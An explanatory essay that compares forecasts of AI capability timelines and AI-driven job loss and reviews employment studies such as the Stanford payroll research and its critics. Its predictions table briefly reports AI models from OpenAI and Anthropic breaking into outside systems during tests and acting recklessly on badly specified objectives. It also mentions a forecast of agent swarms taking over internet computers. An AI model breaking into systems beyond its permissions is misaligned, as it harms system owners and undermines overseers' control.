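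People have tried to misuse AI. Anthropic (2026) described activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and biological misuse. According to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, some of it was research that could have led to biological weapons, and the company has strengthened the safeguards on its latest models. These cases show that some people want to use AI this way, but not that AI gave anyone an ability they would otherwise have lacked. Only a new trial with current models could measure that. The danger is easier to see in computer security, where models have already broken into real systems.

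### Two forecasts, two decades apart

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all of its forecasters said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest estimate had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

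The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a 2022 tournament on existential risk, reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May it asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

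Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Replacing the best AI researchers involves one occupation, but the panel's milestone requires AI to succeed in every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the slowest one. An AI that transformed AI research in 2027 might still be worse than a good lawyer or therapist for years. The panel's dates also assume that the milestone arrives this century. If someone gave 2050 as their median date on that assumption, but saw a 20% chance that the milestone would not arrive before 2100, their overall chance of seeing it by 2050 would be only 40%.

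The definitions don't explain the whole difference, though. The forecasters also disagree about the pace of progress. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as hard as beating 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, yet the AI Futures Project gives the first a substantial chance of happening about 20 years before the panel's median dates. The panel answered before the break-in at Hugging Face and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and some of its members may have changed their minds since.

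The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is relevant evidence, but the speedup may not last, and some parts of research may be hard to automate. The project's forecasting model is also sensitive to a few uncertain numbers. When Jaffe and Sherburn entered their three-month doubling time, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that better research taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that eight small tasks reflect research at the leading laboratories.

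People will soon be able to check the forecast for 2027. If AI cannot do the work of the best AI researchers by the end of that year, and nobody has deliberately slowed progress, the AI Futures Project will have been too confident. The panel's dates will be harder to test for a long time, but they would look much too late if AI mastered several very different professions by 2030.

### Predictions and results

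The table compares some of the main claims with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Who and when | Claim or prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, May 2026 | AI is "still not very good at reasoning" | Wrong for mathematics, where Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| LeCun, 2026 | AI is "completely helpless" in the physical world | Too strong, though robots have yet to match people at unfamiliar housework |
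| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI researchers are nowhere close to recursive self-improvement | Less secure: Opus 5.5 beat experts at designing experiments in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, which did not cover choosing problems |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests |
| Marcus, September 2026 | Machines are not trying to take over at present | Holds so far: Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents |
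| Russell, 2019 | Machines will pursue badly specified objectives in harmful ways | Happened on a small scale, although the models were reckless more than literal-minded |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI could guide a novice through work that once needed a trained virologist | Models from mid-2025 made no significant difference in Hong and colleagues' trial, which did not test newer ones |
| Amodei, after the July break-in | Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computers | Has not happened, but the period has not ended |
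| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to replace the best AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 | Too early to judge |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April and May 2026 | AI will outperform strong professionals in all non-physical occupations around 2047–2050 | Too early to judge |

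## Competing forecasts of job loss

Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year later, Yann LeCun said it was "ridiculously stupid" to think that AI would erase 20% of jobs. Much of their disagreement is about whether AI will resemble earlier machines, which took over some tasks and left others to people, or will be able to do nearly everything employers pay people to do.

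### What Amodei, LeCun and Ng expect

Amodei's two figures don't fit together neatly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts business and analytical jobs at about 20% of the US labour force. If a third of those jobs are entry-level, losing half of the entry-level ones would put about 3.4% of the labour force out of work. That would raise US unemployment from 4.2%, its level in June 2026, to less than 8%, even if nobody who lost a job found another. If twice as many jobs were counted as white-collar, unemployment would rise to 11%. It would reach 20% only if the losses spread well beyond junior office workers.

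Amodei's forecast has also shifted several times. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts the changes. In January 2026 Amodei described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" that could create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very low-paid people. In May he was more hopeful, and said that when AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. By June he was worried again, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he saw a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", which might be an intrinsic property of a technology that copies human thinking so broadly. This forecast is more cautious than his 2025 forecast and harder to test.

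Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. This doesn't strictly contradict the original forecast by his chief executive, Amodei, which runs until May 2030. But if McCrory is right, unemployment would have much less time to reach 10–20%.

LeCun accepts that some jobs will disappear, and he expects people to manage AI agents as bosses now manage staff. He told Axios that other jobs would replace those lost, and that new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to produce the expected productivity gains. A 15-year delay would make Amodei's five-year forecast wrong, but it would still allow large job losses in the late 2030s.

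LeCun also advises people to ask economists about jobs, but economists only partly support him. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports a May poll of US economists on whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. With answers weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. More than half thought AI would reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers. So few economists share Amodei's forecast, but most are unwilling to dismiss it as LeCun does, and many expect AI to reduce pay in ways the unemployment rate would not show.

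Andrew Ng told the NDTV World Summit in October 2026 that mass job loss was unlikely, according to IANS's *AI unlikely to cause mass job losses, reskilling will create opportunities* (2026). He argued that AI makes workers more productive, which lets companies expand and hire. As an example, he said that US job advertisements for software engineering had increased. He added that current AI systems cannot eliminate the vast majority of jobs. Amodei could agree with that, because he is worried about what AI will be able to do in a few years. Ng also advised workers to learn new skills, which is sensible, though he founded a teaching company that could benefit from this advice.

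### Hinton and the radiologists

Fore reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ predicts mass unemployment is on its way* that Geoffrey Hinton predicts mass unemployment and says technology leaders are "betting on AI replacing a lot of workers". The prediction is hard to check because "mass unemployment" could mean 10% or 50%. Hinton was much more specific in 2016, when he told a conference that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

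Ten years later, demand for radiologists is growing fast. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports that their average pay was $571,000 in 2025. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians. Technicians run the scanners and don't interpret the images, so their shortage is weak evidence about Hinton's prediction, but it suggests that AI has not reduced demand for scans.

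In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, a commentary on a conservative website, Bolt (2026) writes that Hinton now admits he was wrong. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been thinking only about image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This defence is partly fair, because AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan. But Hinton drew a conclusion about the whole profession from a reasonable prediction about one task, and radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and talk to patients.

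The radiology example is a reason not to forecast job losses from a list of what AI can do. It is less useful for predicting the effects of AI that could also do the rest of a radiologist's work. An economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez makes the same exception, saying that most jobs will be reasonably safe unless AI makes a "quantum leap" to something like AGI.

### How automation destroys and creates work

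Economists who study automation treat a job as a collection of tasks. When a machine takes over some of those tasks, a firm needs fewer workers to produce the same amount, which economists call displacement. If AI does half the work of preparing company accounts, a firm that employed 100 accountants needs only 50.

However, the firm can now charge less, and customers may buy more. If they buy twice as much accounting, the firm still needs 100 accountants, and if they buy 20% more, it needs 60. Employment in an occupation rises only if demand grows faster than productivity. Ng is relying on this for software engineers, as was Amodei when he mentioned the Jevons paradox in May. The paradox is named after an economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. But if workers become ten times as productive, as in Amodei's example, customers have to buy ten times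 as much to keep them all in work. That might happen with software, which has an enormous number of possible uses, but it is hard to imagine with tax returns, because most people file one a year.

People who save money on tax returns spend it on other things, though, such as restaurant meals, which creates work for cooks and waiters. This helps total employment more than it helps the accountants, who may not want to become waiters or may live far from the new jobs.

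Automation also creates new tasks. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. LeCun's managers of AI agents would be another example. People got these jobs because machines could not do them. If AI is a general substitute for labour, it could do many of the new tasks too, and the main historical reason for optimism would no longer apply.

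McCrory thinks AI is still far from that. He reports that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any single occupation in the US Labor Department's database, and that users who know more about a subject succeed more often and recover better from the model's mistakes. This is good evidence that people and today's AI work well together, but it can't show how long AI will be unable to do the remaining tasks.

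The same reasoning explains why forecasts for young workers differ. According to Axios, AI improves the work of entry-level staff more than that of top performers, which could make junior employees better value. But companies often give juniors the routine work that AI does best, such as reviewing documents, and they need experienced people to catch AI's errors. A firm that reasons this way will hire fewer beginners and may later have nobody to promote.

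### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the task model to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. His formula is short:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could do or speed up about 20% of work, measured by wages. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, so AI would affect 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6%, of all tasks. Experiments in writing and customer service suggested that AI would save 27% of labour costs. Labour accounts for a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so AI would reduce their total cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over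 the decade, or about 0.07% a year.

The inputs are open to question because the 23% came from research on computer vision and the experiments used much weaker models than those of 2026. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs. The first row is Acemoglu's, and the others are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Assumption | Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
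|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Illustration: companies use AI for all of the exposed tasks | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Illustration: the cost saving also doubles | 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Illustration: AI also affects half of all tasks | 50% | 28.8% | 14.4% | 1.4% |

Published estimates vary almost as much. Karger and colleagues report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel arrived at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year using different assumptions about adoption and the share of tasks that companies can profitably automate. The formula is also an approximation that works best for small changes, and it leaves out new products and faster scientific discovery. Amodei expects AI's largest effects to come from science and from AI that builds better AI, so he could accept Acemoglu's arithmetic and still think the resulting estimate is far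 too low.

A low estimate of AI's productivity gains is no reason to expect few job losses. If a company replaces its call-centre staff with AI that is only slightly cheaper, the staff lose their jobs, but prices hardly fall, so customers have little extra money to spend and few new jobs appear elsewhere. Acemoglu himself told the Chicago pollsters that AI would displace customer service workers and many others in services. A much more productive AI might displace more people, but it would also do more to raise demand.

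### What 560 people forecast

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and participants spent an average of about eight hours on it. The researchers had invited almost 4,900 experts, so those who took part may be unusual. They had hoped to recruit famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two from that group participated.

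Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

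The main measure of job loss is labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Participation in 2050, overall forecast | Participation in 2050 if progress is rapid | Support for retraining | Support for basic income | Support for a job guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
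| Economists | 61% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 72% | 37% | 14% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 60.0% | 54.0% | 69% | 35% | 35% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 58.2% | 54.6% | 76% | 39% | 29% |
| Public | 59% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 79% | 48% | 57% |

Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the fall in participation from 62%, its level in February 2026, to 55%. In the slow scenario, the economists expect participation of 59.2%, mainly because the population is ageing. The researchers attribute the remaining 4.2 percentage points to AI. This is 60% of the 7-point fall, or about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million. The Congressional Budget Office forecasts participation of about 62% in 2050, so the economists expect a lower rate than the official forecast even if AI advances slowly.

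They nevertheless expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050 under rapid progress. People who stop looking for work leave the labour force and no longer count as unemployed. Together, the two forecasts mean that about 52% of adults would have a job, compared with about 60% in 2025. Unemployment could therefore stay well below Amodei's 10–20% even if a much smaller share of adults worked.

The economists don't expect a "white-collar bloodbath" either. Even if AI progresses rapidly, they think business and analytical jobs will keep their present share of the labour force. The AI specialists expect that share to fall slightly, to 18%. The economists expect manual and industrial jobs to fall from 13% to 8% of the labour force, and care and service jobs to grow. The rapid scenario includes very capable robots, which may explain why manual workers do worst.

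If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects real median household income to rise from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050. But workers' share of national income would fall from 55% to 45%, and the richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth, up from 71%.

These are middle estimates from people who are very unsure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the economists' typical 80% range for participation in 2050 under rapid progress as 45.5% to 61%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's prominent display of historical data may have kept the forecasts too close to the past.

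### Retraining, basic income and guaranteed jobs

All four groups support retraining. The survey described a programme that would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for two years, and economists thought it would raise labour-force participation by half a percentage point in 2030, or by a full point if AI progress was rapid. The economists were almost evenly divided on a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult, paid for by a 15% value-added tax. They expected it to reduce participation by two points and not to raise growth.

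The largest disagreement is about a federal guarantee of a job paying at least $15 an hour, which the public is about four times as likely as the economists to support. The economists expected this policy to raise labor force participation more than any of the others, but 57% opposed it, so keeping people in work can't be their only aim.

The researchers asked for views on each policy without specifying a scenario. An economist who opposes basic income today might want it if AI made most work unnecessary, and some respondents wrote that rapid progress would make it inevitable. Amodei wants wage insurance, which compensates people who have to accept lower-paid jobs, and would likewise add long-term income support if the demand for labour fell permanently. Benjamin Hyman and colleagues found that wage insurance for Americans displaced by foreign trade shortened unemployment by about 16 weeks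 on average and raised total earnings by over $18,000. It helped people find other jobs, so it would do much less if there were too few jobs to find.

### Why the economists disagree

Forecasts of job loss may differ because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the main disagreement was about the pace of AI. Karger and colleagues found that the economists in their study disagreed mainly about the economic effects.

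They examined the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they are spread. Imagine choosing a scenario at random according to the economists' probabilities, then choosing an economist, then drawing an outcome from the range that economist considers possible. For participation in 2050, the variance of the outcomes has these sources:

- Each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen in a given scenario accounts for 57%.
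- Disagreement between economists about what would happen in a given scenario accounts for 40%.
- Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur accounts for 3.5%.
- Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur accounts for 0.2%.

Disagreement about economic effects accounts for about 200 times as much of the variance in forecasts as disagreement about the pace of AI. But most of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty about what to expect, not from disagreement among them.

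The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because survey respondents give rapid progress a low probability, which limits how much variance it can add. If it has a 14% chance and would lower participation by 4 percentage points, the difference between scenarios contributes 0.14 × 0.86 × 4², or about 1.9, to a total variance of about 45. That is roughly 4%, close to the actual result, though a 4-point drop in participation would still matter a great deal to the people who lost their jobs.

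The scenarios are also broad, so two economists who imagine rapid progress may have very different machines in mind, and the calculation would count some of that difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, since the economists' written explanations described similar kinds of AI. Their finding may not extend to the public argument, where disagreements are wider. LeCun doubts both that human-level AI is near and that the economy would absorb it quickly, so persuading him about the technology would remove only one of his reasons for rejecting Amodei's forecast.

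### If nobody needs people's work

Mass job loss and loss of control both depend on AI that can replace people. A system that could do the work of most programmers, lawyers and managers would have many of the skills needed to gain power, though it would not necessarily seek it. If AI cannot replace these workers, that would also count against the first step of the argument for catastrophe. A low unemployment rate is much weaker evidence, because companies may be slow to adopt systems that are already dangerous.

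In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues connect job loss to catastrophe more directly, arguing that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government that ignores its workers may face strikes and lose tax revenue. If AI did the work and its owners paid the taxes, that pressure would weaken. The owners could also use their wealth to push for laws that make it easier to replace more people. This could happen even if no company wanted it, because a company that kept its human staff might lose business to one that didn't.

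Amodei has the same worry. He told Axios that democracy relies on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". Permanently losing that leverage would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived and had a comfortable income.

One objection is that people can have political power without working. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers, and politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners live among working relatives who expect pensions of their own, and that votes count only if officials and soldiers respect elections. Still, the example shows that people do not lose their influence as soon as they stop working.

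The argument also depends on far more job loss than most forecasters expect. In the economists' forecast for rapid AI progress, more than half of adults are still in the labour force in 2050 and workers receive 45% of national income, so a government could not ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which AI is better and cheaper than people at almost everything.

Governments could also spread the ownership of AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests basic income, public wealth funds and shared equity if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. These measures would protect people's incomes more reliably than their influence, because someone living on a payment the government can cut has less bargaining power than a worker who can strike. Shares people own outright would be safer, as long as courts kept enforcing property rights. People could also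 win these measures more easily while employers still needed workers.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of how governments treat citizens they don't need. Many of these governments need little from their citizens and give them little say in politics. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive sudden wealth. However, Norwegians still do most of their country's work, so Norway's example doesn't show how its government would treat them if it didn't need them.

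## What employment data show so far

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, so AI has not yet caused anything like mass unemployment. But hiring is weaker than that figure suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Unemployment could fall in the same month because the two numbers come from separate surveys, one of households and one of employers. The employer survey has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, so a fall of 6,000 is statistically indistinguishable from no change. First estimates are also often wrong. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported 165,000 new jobs for October. A month later, the bureau cut its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000,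 according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that employers attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million layoffs and discharges nationwide in a typical month.

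The count could be too low because it leaves out companies that freeze hiring or don't replace people who leave. Goldman separately estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, roughly twice the rate of announced layoffs.

It could also be too high, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Telling investors that AI has made staff unnecessary sounds better than admitting to overhiring. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, calls AI a convenient scapegoat and says that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting.

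The monthly figures are a further reason for doubt. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, says employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May, about 40% of that month's total. In October they cited it for 1,265, which is 97% fewer. AI's ability to replace workers did not fall that much in five months, so the swing must reflect a few large announcements or a change in the reasons companies prefer to give. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not an AI system then does those workers' jobs.

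Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting these jobs from the layoff count would not give AI's net effect, because the count is incomplete and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. A laid-off graphic designer is also unlikely to take one of these jobs as an electrician.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study the workforce. The researchers found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, mostly because of slower hiring. Actual white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end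 of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by three Stanford researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). The study uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients together employ over 26 million US workers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month.

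The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. An occupation is exposed if current AI could do or speed up many of its tasks, whether or not employers use it. The main exposure scores came from GPT-4, which rated individual tasks. They then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22–25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed of the five occupation groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The researchers say that young workers' employment in the exposed groups is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

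The change in employment has come mainly from firms hiring fewer young people in these occupations. Young workers who already have such jobs are leaving them no faster than young workers elsewhere. Base pay has not diverged in the same way as employment.

The gap was 15% in July 2025 on the same measure. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they are not comparable with the 19%. After the researchers improved their data processing, that model's results became more sensitive to its setup. This is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect, as the researchers say in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

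### Why a 19% gap does not mean 19% of jobs lost

Suppose the occupations more exposed to AI employ 100 young people, and the less exposed ones also employ 100. If ten people who would have become programmers train as nurses instead, the more exposed occupations employ 90 and the others 110. Employment is then 18% lower in the more exposed group than in the other, although all 200 people still have jobs.

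The real figures are close to this example. The exposed occupations employed about 57% of young workers in 2022, so their 11% decline reduced young people's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations offset most of that loss, and total employment at ages 22–25 fell by only 1.9%. This age group is less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in its employment has little effect on the overall figure.

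People who end up in another occupation may still be worse off. In *Graduating into Disruption*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measured exposure by the subject a person studied, using the jobs that graduates in that subject typically took before generative AI spread. This let them follow, for example, a computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop. For graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

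### Ageing, interest rates and remote work

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) offer a different explanation for the Stanford results. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and would not want people to blame AI for unemployment, but their argument is easy to check.

They imagine an occupation with 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65 that hires nobody and lays nobody off for a year. The 22–25 group starts with 400 workers. A year later, the 25-year-olds have turned 26 and left the group, and no new 22-year-olds have joined, so it has shrunk by a quarter, to 300. The 35–40 group has also lost its 40-year-olds, but people who were 34 have replaced them, so its size is unchanged.

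A milder slowdown in hiring produces the same pattern over a longer period. If the occupation hires 80 new 22-year-olds a year instead of 100, the youngest group falls from 400 to 320 after four years, while the older groups stay the same size. A 20% cut in hiring that lasts four years would therefore produce a decline about as large as the Stanford gap.

Ageing explains why a hiring slowdown affects the youngest group first, but not why hiring fell more in exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet point to interest rates as the reason for that difference. The Federal Reserve began raising rates sharply in March 2022. Information, finance and professional services are sensitive to borrowing costs, and they employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations but less than 2% of those in the least exposed.

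The timing supports them. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. Almost half of the decline for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, and few large companies could have reorganised their work around a new and unreliable chatbot so quickly. Advertisements for junior and senior jobs also fell roughly in parallel, whereas a technology that mainly replaced beginners should have reduced junior advertisements more.

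Harvard economist David Deming also thinks the decline started too early for AI to be the cause and suspects remote work instead, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Researchers at the New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do from home.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed occupations while allowing for differences in remote work, the share of workers with degrees and sensitivity to interest rates. The table gives the employment gap for workers aged 22–25 under each comparison, with a 95% range calculated from the published standard errors.

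| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 10.8 to 25.0 |
| Interest rates | 17.8 points | 9.8 to 25.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | 6.2 to 24.2 |
| Education | 9.1 points | −1.3 to 19.5 |
| All three together | 8.0 points | −3.2 to 19.2 |

Allowing for interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged, and remote work accounts for only a small part of it. The researchers add that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. That argument works for data up to June 2026 but will be less useful for later data, because the Fed has started raising rates again. Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that the Fed will probably raise them again on 9 December.

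Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Allowing for it halves the gap, and allowing for all three factors gives a range that includes zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that if AI is best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, it will mostly threaten graduate jobs, so comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates will hide some of the damage. This is reasonable, but it means it is hard to tell from the study whether AI or something else has reduced demand for young graduates.

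The Stanford researchers checked whether young people in exposed occupations had begun to age out of the group at a different rate, and found no meaningful change. They also say that firms cut hiring by more than the normal flow of people ageing in and out of the group would explain. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so people enter them later, and a general hiring slowdown could affect the 22–25 group more. But the researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. They also found one among workers aged 18–21, although that sample is small.

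Their other argument is that young people's employment fell in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, but not in those where AI mostly assists workers. They separated the two groups using the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies how people use Claude. High interest rates would not obviously produce that difference. The researchers nonetheless call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

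Both sides could be partly right about different periods. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are more likely than AI to have caused the decline in 2022 and early 2023, when few companies used AI. They are less convincing explanations for the increase from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, when AI was much better and more widely used.

### Studies that find little or no effect

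Some of the contrary evidence uses better data on who uses AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied detailed data on Danish workers and workplaces and, according to Iscenko and Curto Millet's summary, found "precise zeros" for AI's effects on earnings and hours, meaning that their estimates were close to zero and precise enough to rule out large effects. Early-career employment in Denmark did decline, but the decline did not come from workplaces that adopted AI.

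Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 study is strong evidence against a large effect in Denmark in the first years of generative AI, but it can't cover the much stronger systems of 2026. Comparing workplaces that adopt AI with those that don't can also miss hiring cuts caused by AI. If a firm that uses AI takes customers from one that doesn't, the second firm may be the one that stops hiring.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, regularly checks US data. On 14 October it again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that a year earlier the lab had found the mix of occupations changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was widespread.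 These results mostly agree with the Stanford study, which also found no economy-wide displacement. Figures for the whole workforce could easily fail to show a change confined to a small age group.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study graduates aged 22–25 in June, July and August 2026. Graduate unemployment is always higher in those months, so they compared summer 2026 with previous summers. They found no significant rise in unemployment, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees.

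Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one, a group the official unemployment rate leaves out. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

Their result conflicts less with the Stanford study than it seems to. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café instead lowers employment in an occupation exposed to AI without raising unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the previous four years, so any damage AI had done by 2025 is already in their baseline. The survey also has a far smaller sample than ADP's records and could miss a modest change. But their finding counts against the idea that this year's graduates met a sudden collapse in the job market.

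Unemployment among young people without degrees has also risen over the past three years. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* treats this as a sign that AI is probably not driving the weak job market, since these workers are less likely to have jobs exposed to AI. The rise is a good reason to suspect a general slowdown, though AI could still be adding to graduates' difficulties.

### Longer job searches

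In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) of the Cleveland Fed found in November that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing or leaving jobs any faster than others.

Unemployment can rise without more layoffs if unemployed people take longer to find jobs. If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 25% of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at 1/(1 + 25), or about 3.8%. If only 20% find a job each month, the unemployment rate rises to 1/(1 + 20), or about 4.8%.

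A 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reported that unemployment was rising among the most exposed workers, but no faster than among the least exposed. In January, economists at the Dallas Fed attributed lower employment among exposed young workers mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the workforce, as many students do. They did not find that unemployed people were having unusual trouble finding work. Statistics usually classify unemployed people by their last occupation, so people who have never had a job aren't assigned one. Kaymak's method may therefore miss many of the new graduates who matter most in the Stanford and Dallas results.

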